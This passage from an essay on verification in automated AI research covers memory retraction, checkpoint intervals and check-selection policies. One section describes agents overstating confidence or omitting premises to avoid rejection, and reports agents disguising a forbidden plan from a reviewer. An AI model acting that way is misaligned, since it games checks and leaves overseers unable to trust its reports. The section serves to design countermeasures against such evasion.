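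*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of retraction. An agent had to decide whether to publish items such as software libraries and datasets. It could check each item with a tool, at a cost, or rely on its memory of an earlier check. An item passed only if everything it depended on passed too. In one simulated history, a library called grouse passed in the first session. It used a model called aspen, which was signed with a security key called onyx. In session 23, the user mentioned that someone had revoked the key, and in session 29 the user asked the agent to publish grouse. The agent could retrieve only a few memories at a time, and it published the library because it retrieved the earlier pass but nothing about onyx.

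When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the items invalidated by a failed dependency. The rate rose from 55% for items one link from the failure to 71% for those three or more links away. When the agent could see its whole memory, it still published 25% of all the invalidated items, so lack of space was only part of the problem.

The researchers' system, Tether, adds one field to the record of each check, listing the exact versions of the items that the verdict relied on. Before showing the agent a stored "passed", Tether follows these links through the whole memory. If any item it reaches has failed or has a newer version, Tether changes the verdict to "unsettled", much as Doyle's system changes IN to OUT, and the agent checks the item again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the failing items and ran 37% fewer checks than if it had checked everything.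 Discarding all stored verdicts after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

Existing memory systems did worse than Tether in different ways. With Mem0, the agent relied on its memory and published 42% of the failing items. With A-Mem and Graphiti, it published about 9%, but mostly because it rechecked more than 80% of the items anyway.

Tether's result depends on recording the links. When users stated what an item depended on in the same session as its check, Tether recorded 99.8% of the true links. When they stated it in a different session, the agent published 9.4% to 22.1% of the failing items. The system was also less safe with language models that were worse at writing the records. All the necessary links were stated somewhere in these conversations, but many premises in research are never stated.

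The task was also easier than research in other ways. The items had exact version numbers, and the checking tool always gave the right answer. One of the three simulated settings involved datasets, analyses and papers, but no tool can determine with certainty whether an analysis is right. Tether also treats every dependency as essential. If R4 failed, Tether would mark R6 as unsettled even though R5 still supported it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a system called StateGraph that does look for alternative support, but errors in identifying dependencies can still lead it to revise too much or too little.

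A smaller test shows less benefit from following the links. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a memory that passes changes down a chain of dependencies and tested it with 300 questions about 100 invented cases. Turning this feature off raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Every chain had only two links, and the researchers supplied the links, so the test provides little evidence about long chains or missing records. Yiqi Wang led both this study and the one on Tether, so they are not independent evidence.

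PACMI labels withdrawn memories as outdated or in need of verification instead of deleting them, so it can still use them to answer questions about the past. A research program has good reason to do the same. If it deleted R1, a later agent might create the same faulty labels again, and nobody could see why R2 had once been accepted.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a way to look for dependencies that nobody recorded. A model lists earlier statements that a new observation might undermine, and a second step checks each one against the original evidence. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, while a general conversation about trains does not. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the method may miss some dependencies.

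Withdrawing a belief also doesn't undo what an agent has done because of it. *MemTX* (2026) revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside until an agent can rebuild them from sound sources, and reverses actions where possible. It logs actions that can't be reversed, such as a refund that has already gone out, as permanent effects. In the honesty example, the developers could restore the model from before the R4 training run, but they could not recall answers it had already given to users.

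## Which intermediate results should be checked?

A program can withdraw a false result only after something has exposed it, and it usually can't afford to check every result thoroughly. Let p be the chance that a result contains a primary error, s the chance that a check detects such an error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth

p × s × L − c

If the budget doesn't cover every check worth doing, the program should start with the checks that prevent the most loss relative to the resources they use.

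The simplest measure of L is the number of results that would lose their support. In the invented example about an honest model, suppose R1, the labelled dataset, has a 5% chance of being wrong. An error in R1 would remove support for four results, R1 to R4, but not for R6, because the behavioural test R5 would still support it. Suppose R4, the training result, has a 10% chance of containing an error of its own, which would affect only R4. If both checks detect 80% of errors, checking R1 saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.16 results on average, and checking R4 saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08. If the two checks need the same resources, the program should check R1 first, even though R4 is twice as likely to contain an error of its own.

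The order reverses if checking R1 takes more than twice as much work, as it might if people had to relabel all 10,000 answers. But relabelling a small sample can be enough to reveal a serious fault. If the labelling agent had mislabelled one answer in five, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one wrong label 99% of the time. Rerunning the labelling script would take even less work, but it would reproduce the same labels, so s would be close to zero.

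The timing of a check also affects L. Checking R1 before R2 exists can prevent the false conclusions and save the computing time for three later results.

### How alternative support changes the count

The count for R1 would rise from four to six if R5 also relied on R1's dataset.

R6 should also count for more than the other results because developers will act on it. Suppose losing it would be as bad as losing 20 ordinary results, R5 has its own 10% chance of being wrong, and R2 and R3 are sound. An error in R1 or R4 leaves R6 unsupported only if R5 is wrong too, so R1 and R4 each have another 0.1 × 20 = 2 at stake. Ignoring the small chance that R1 and R4 both contain errors, the expected loss is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 for R1 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for R4. The route through R4 fails about 15% of the time, so R5 has 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 at stake and an expected loss of 0.4, which now makes it the most valuable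 result to check.

Both routes assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, and this assumption matters more than any of these results. If it has a 10% chance of being false, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, five times the expected loss for R5.

*Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) applies similar reasoning to databases. In its example, ten database entries each name a different company founded by the same person. If a verification tool has marked all ten as correct, all ten labels would have to be wrong for the person not to be a founder. If it has marked all ten as incorrect, a single wrong label would mean that the person is a founder after all. And if one entry is almost certainly correct, checking the other nine is a waste of effort, however doubtful they are. Ranking entries only by their chance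 of error would not take this into account.

One method traces each conclusion back to the entries behind it and picks the checks that most reduce a worst-case measure of error. In case studies, it produced reliable conclusions with much less effort than checking everything. However, the method assumes that labelling errors are independent, which they would not be if one language model misread the same person's name in ten entries.

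### How often to check a long chain

People who run long computations have studied when to check since the 1970s. They periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the program's state from which they can restart after a failure. Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found that the best interval for crashes is approximately

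√(2 × checkpoint cost × mean time between failures)

Young calculated that an IBM computer that failed about every 14.7 hours should save its state every 21 minutes if each save took 15 seconds. Young assumed that operators notice a failure almost as soon as it happens.

Nobody notices a silent error, such as a flipped bit in memory, until a check finds it. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give the corresponding interval when the computer verifies its state just before each save:

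√((verification cost + checkpoint cost) × mean time between errors)

The factor of 2 disappears because a silent error comes to light only at the end of the interval, so the whole interval has to be repeated, whereas a crash happens halfway through on average. Let W be the length of the interval, C the time a checkpoint takes, V the time verification takes and μ the mean time between errors. The wasted share of time is about C/W + W/(2μ) for crashes and (V + C)/W + W/μ for silent errors. Each sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives the two formulas.

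Suppose an automated research program makes one silent error per 200 tasks, and verifying and saving its state costs as much as 2 tasks. The second formula gives √(2 × 200) = 20, so the program should make a verified checkpoint every 20 tasks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact formula for the expected cost, which gives these figures for the example:

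| Tasks between verified checkpoints | Extra work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 202% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 40 | 28% |
| 100 | 68% |

Missing the best interval by a factor of two makes little difference. An imperfect check matters much more, because both formulas for silent errors assume that verification catches every error. A 20-task segment contains an error 9.5% of the time. If the check catches only 80% of faulty segments, about 2.1% of the accepted ones are still wrong, and a program of 1,000 tasks finishes without an error only 35% of the time.

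Zhao and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with numbers of up to 16 digits. The model made a mistake in about 4.9% of steps, and 51 of 100 unchecked chains were correct. When a perfect check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, required the least total work, as they had predicted from earlier data. In another test, they checked every four steps and redid any segment that failed. Only 1 of 100 chains failed, and the average work per chain was equivalent to 25.2 steps instead of 16.

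In that test, a conventional program combined the formulas for several steps into one, so checking a segment didn't require repeating each step. The test counted this as no extra effort, but most research has no such shortcut. Zhao and colleagues note that if the effort of a check grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers, checking after every step is best. The 20-task interval therefore suits a check that takes the same effort however many tasks it covers, such as one test of the final output. A reviewer who has to read every task anyway should read each one before the next task uses its result.

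### Why a saved state can preserve an error

A crashed process can't write a checkpoint, so a crash doesn't corrupt the saved state. But after a silent error, the program keeps running and saves the error in its checkpoints. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues explain in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (2017) why keeping several old checkpoints doesn't solve this. The checkpoints take up storage, all of them may be corrupted, and without verification nobody can tell which is the last good one.

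Saving more often can make recovery less likely. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) considers a supercomputer that keeps its last three checkpoints during ten days of work. Errors occur about every 9 hours and take an average of 18 minutes to be detected. If a save takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every good checkpoint is about 1 in 2,600. If a save takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes. The three checkpoints then cover a much shorter period, so the risk rises to about 1 in 2.

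If an agent rewrites its notes after every task and introduces an error, the last version without the error may be gone a few tasks later. The program should keep old versions, which takes very little storage, and label them as unverified until they pass a check.

### Searching back after a failure

When a check fails, a program with many saved states can look for the last sound one by bisection. It tests the middle state, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first error, and so on. With 64 steps between a known good state and a known bad one, this takes 6 checks instead of up to 63. The 2013 paper suggests this kind of search when checkpoints are easy to save but verification takes a lot of work, as is likely with research notes and code.

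Bisection starts only after somebody notices a failure, so it can't find an error that leaves the final result looking normal. It also assumes that every state after the error will fail the check. If the check catches only 80% of bad states and three of the six tests fall on bad states, the search ends in the right place only 51% of the time (0.8³). In a branching dependency graph, the program needs to search each route that leads to the failed result.

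Reading the logs takes fewer resources than testing saved states but is much less reliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite two benchmarks on which automated methods identified the exact faulty step in only 14.2% and 24.1% of cases. Methods that follow dependencies do better than those that read the log chronologically, which is another reason to record the dependency graph.

### Choosing checks before anything fails

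Suppose a program has 1,000 results, of which 20 are wrong. Later work uses 200 of the results, and these are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Twelve of the errors are among the 100 results the agents are least confident in. If a check catches 80% of errors, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Checks | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 16 |
| Check premises before reuse | 200 | 3.2 |
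| Audit a random 10% | 100 | 1.6 |
| Check the least confident 10% | 100 | 9.6 |

**Checking everything** catches the most errors, but a check that wrongly rejects 5% of sound results would also reject 49 good ones, so three out of four rejections would be mistakes. Some kinds of verification can't cover a long project. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current systems for formally verifying agents' plans handle 5 to 30 actions, while an autonomous research assistant may take more than 500. These systems explore the possible sequences of actions, which is far harder than checking 500 finished results once each. The survey proposes verifying only critical segments, such as file deletions and payments, and using automatic tags to find them. These tags would probably miss a faulty dataset, because saving a dataset is an ordinary action.

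**Checking premises before reuse** catches few errors, but those errors would have spread. If each reused result supports ten others, the 3.2 errors caught would have undermined about 32 more results. This policy misses final reports and abandoned ideas because no later agent reuses them, so the program should also check results before making any important decision or giving up a major line of work.

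**Random audits** are mainly useful for estimating how many errors remain, because every result has the same chance of selection. They are an inefficient way to find particular errors. In the example, the audit has an 81% chance of catching at least one error, but showing that errors are rare takes far more checking. A reliable 50-step chain needs an error rate below roughly 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, auditors would have to check about 3,000 results without finding an error, and the conclusion would cover only the kinds of error they can detect.

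**Checking by stated confidence** looks like the most efficient option in the table, but only because the agents tended to be less confident in results that were wrong. If their confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the same 100 checks would catch 1.6 errors, like the random audit. Even in the favourable case, 8 errors remain among the 900 unchecked results. Chakrabarti's results also suggest that such checks would tend to miss errors that follow other errors.

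### Using a cheap check to decide when to pay for a strong one

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a more careful version of the confidence policy. A weak check, such as a model's rating of an answer, gives a score from 0 to 1. The program can accept the answer, reject it, or request a strong check, such as human review.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 20 strong checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running 5. If an answer with score w has probability w of being right, the expected loss, measured in strong checks, is 20 × (1 − w) for accepting it, 5w for rejecting it, and 1 for checking it. The program should accept answers with scores above 0.95, reject those below 0.2, and run the strong check on everything in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds like these whenever the scores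 are calibrated, as they are in this example.

They apply the same penalties to every answer, but a research program should raise the first threshold for premises that support a lot of work. If the penalty for a mistake in R1 were 200 times the penalty for running a strong check, the program should accept R1 without a strong check only if its score is above 0.995.

Calibration alone doesn't make the weak check useful. If 90% of answers are right and the check gives every answer a score of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. With the thresholds above, every answer would need a strong check. The weak check replaces many strong checks only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

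Because real scores may not be calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results from the strong check come in. It also sends a small random share of confidently accepted and rejected answers to the strong check, because errors among them would otherwise go undetected. On mathematics problems and step-by-step puzzles, they report accuracy close to that of running the strong check on every answer, with substantially fewer strong checks.

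The algorithm's guarantee holds whatever the quality of the weak check. It limits the share of wrong answers that the program accepts, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong still depends on how often answers are wrong. With a limit of 10%, about 1.1% of accepted answers can be wrong if one answer in ten is wrong, and about 9% if half are. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the few accepted errors could fall on the premises that the most later results depend on. Finally, it assumes that the strong check is always right, which is least realistic for fuzzy research questions.

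### When agents influence what gets checked

If stated confidence decides which results get a strong check, and training rewards agents for accepted results, agents may learn to state high confidence. A policy based on dependencies has a similar weakness, because an agent can make a premise look unimportant by leaving it out of the record. Training can favour habits that lead to fewer rejections even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. But in Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, agents sometimes tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

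The program can make this harder by counting dependents from logs of the files that agents load, rather than from the agents' reports. It can also choose its random audits after agents submit results, so that they can't prepare only the work they expect someone to check. To find blind spots in the checks, Wang, Wen and colleagues propose planting known errors and comparing which ones are missed by tests, language-model judges and people. Errors that all three miss would be the most important to know about.

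### How much selective checking has saved

The clearest reduction in verification comes from work on mathematics. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes several possible next steps in a solution. Simple rules first discard any step that is malformed or contradicts a known constraint. A small trained model ranks the rest, and the system sends more of them to a compute-intensive verifier when it estimates that the choice is uncertain. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the system was more accurate than majority voting and two other standard methods, with 44% fewer verifier calls.

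Every step that Qu's system keeps has passed the verifier. The system saves effort by checking fewer of the candidates it would have discarded anyway. This saving is encouraging for research programs that generate many alternatives, but it doesn't show that they can safely skip checks on the results they keep. The system also measures uncertainty by how widely the candidates' scores vary, although a wide spread may mean that one candidate is clearly the best.

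Extra computing is sometimes more useful for the original work than for checking it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared ways to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems with the same amount of computing. Of the methods tried after the model had answered, verifying only selected answers worked best, but letting the model reason for longer before answering was more efficient. The paper also counted "harmful flips", in which a second look turned a right answer into a wrong one. If an agent rewrites results that fail a check, a research program should subtract the harm from such flips when estimating the check's value.

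Checks that take very little computation can be worth running on every result. In *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of short tasks, simple rules that needed no model calls produced eight of the nine corrections. With only nine corrections, the proportion could be very different elsewhere, and such rules can't judge whether a label is right. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that no efficient method is known for finding the best combination of imperfect checks, but that choosing the most accurate ones relative to the resources they use works well in practice.

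*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents' first errors were concentrated early in their runs and that accuracy per step never recovered afterward. It recommends checking individual steps, because a monitor that looks only at the final outcome reacts too late. If the risk of error falls during a run, checks should be frequent at first and less frequent later. But first errors would also cluster early if the risk were constant. At 5% per step, half of all runs would have their first error within 14 steps. Early checks are valuable in either case, because an error in the initial plan or dataset can affect the most later work.
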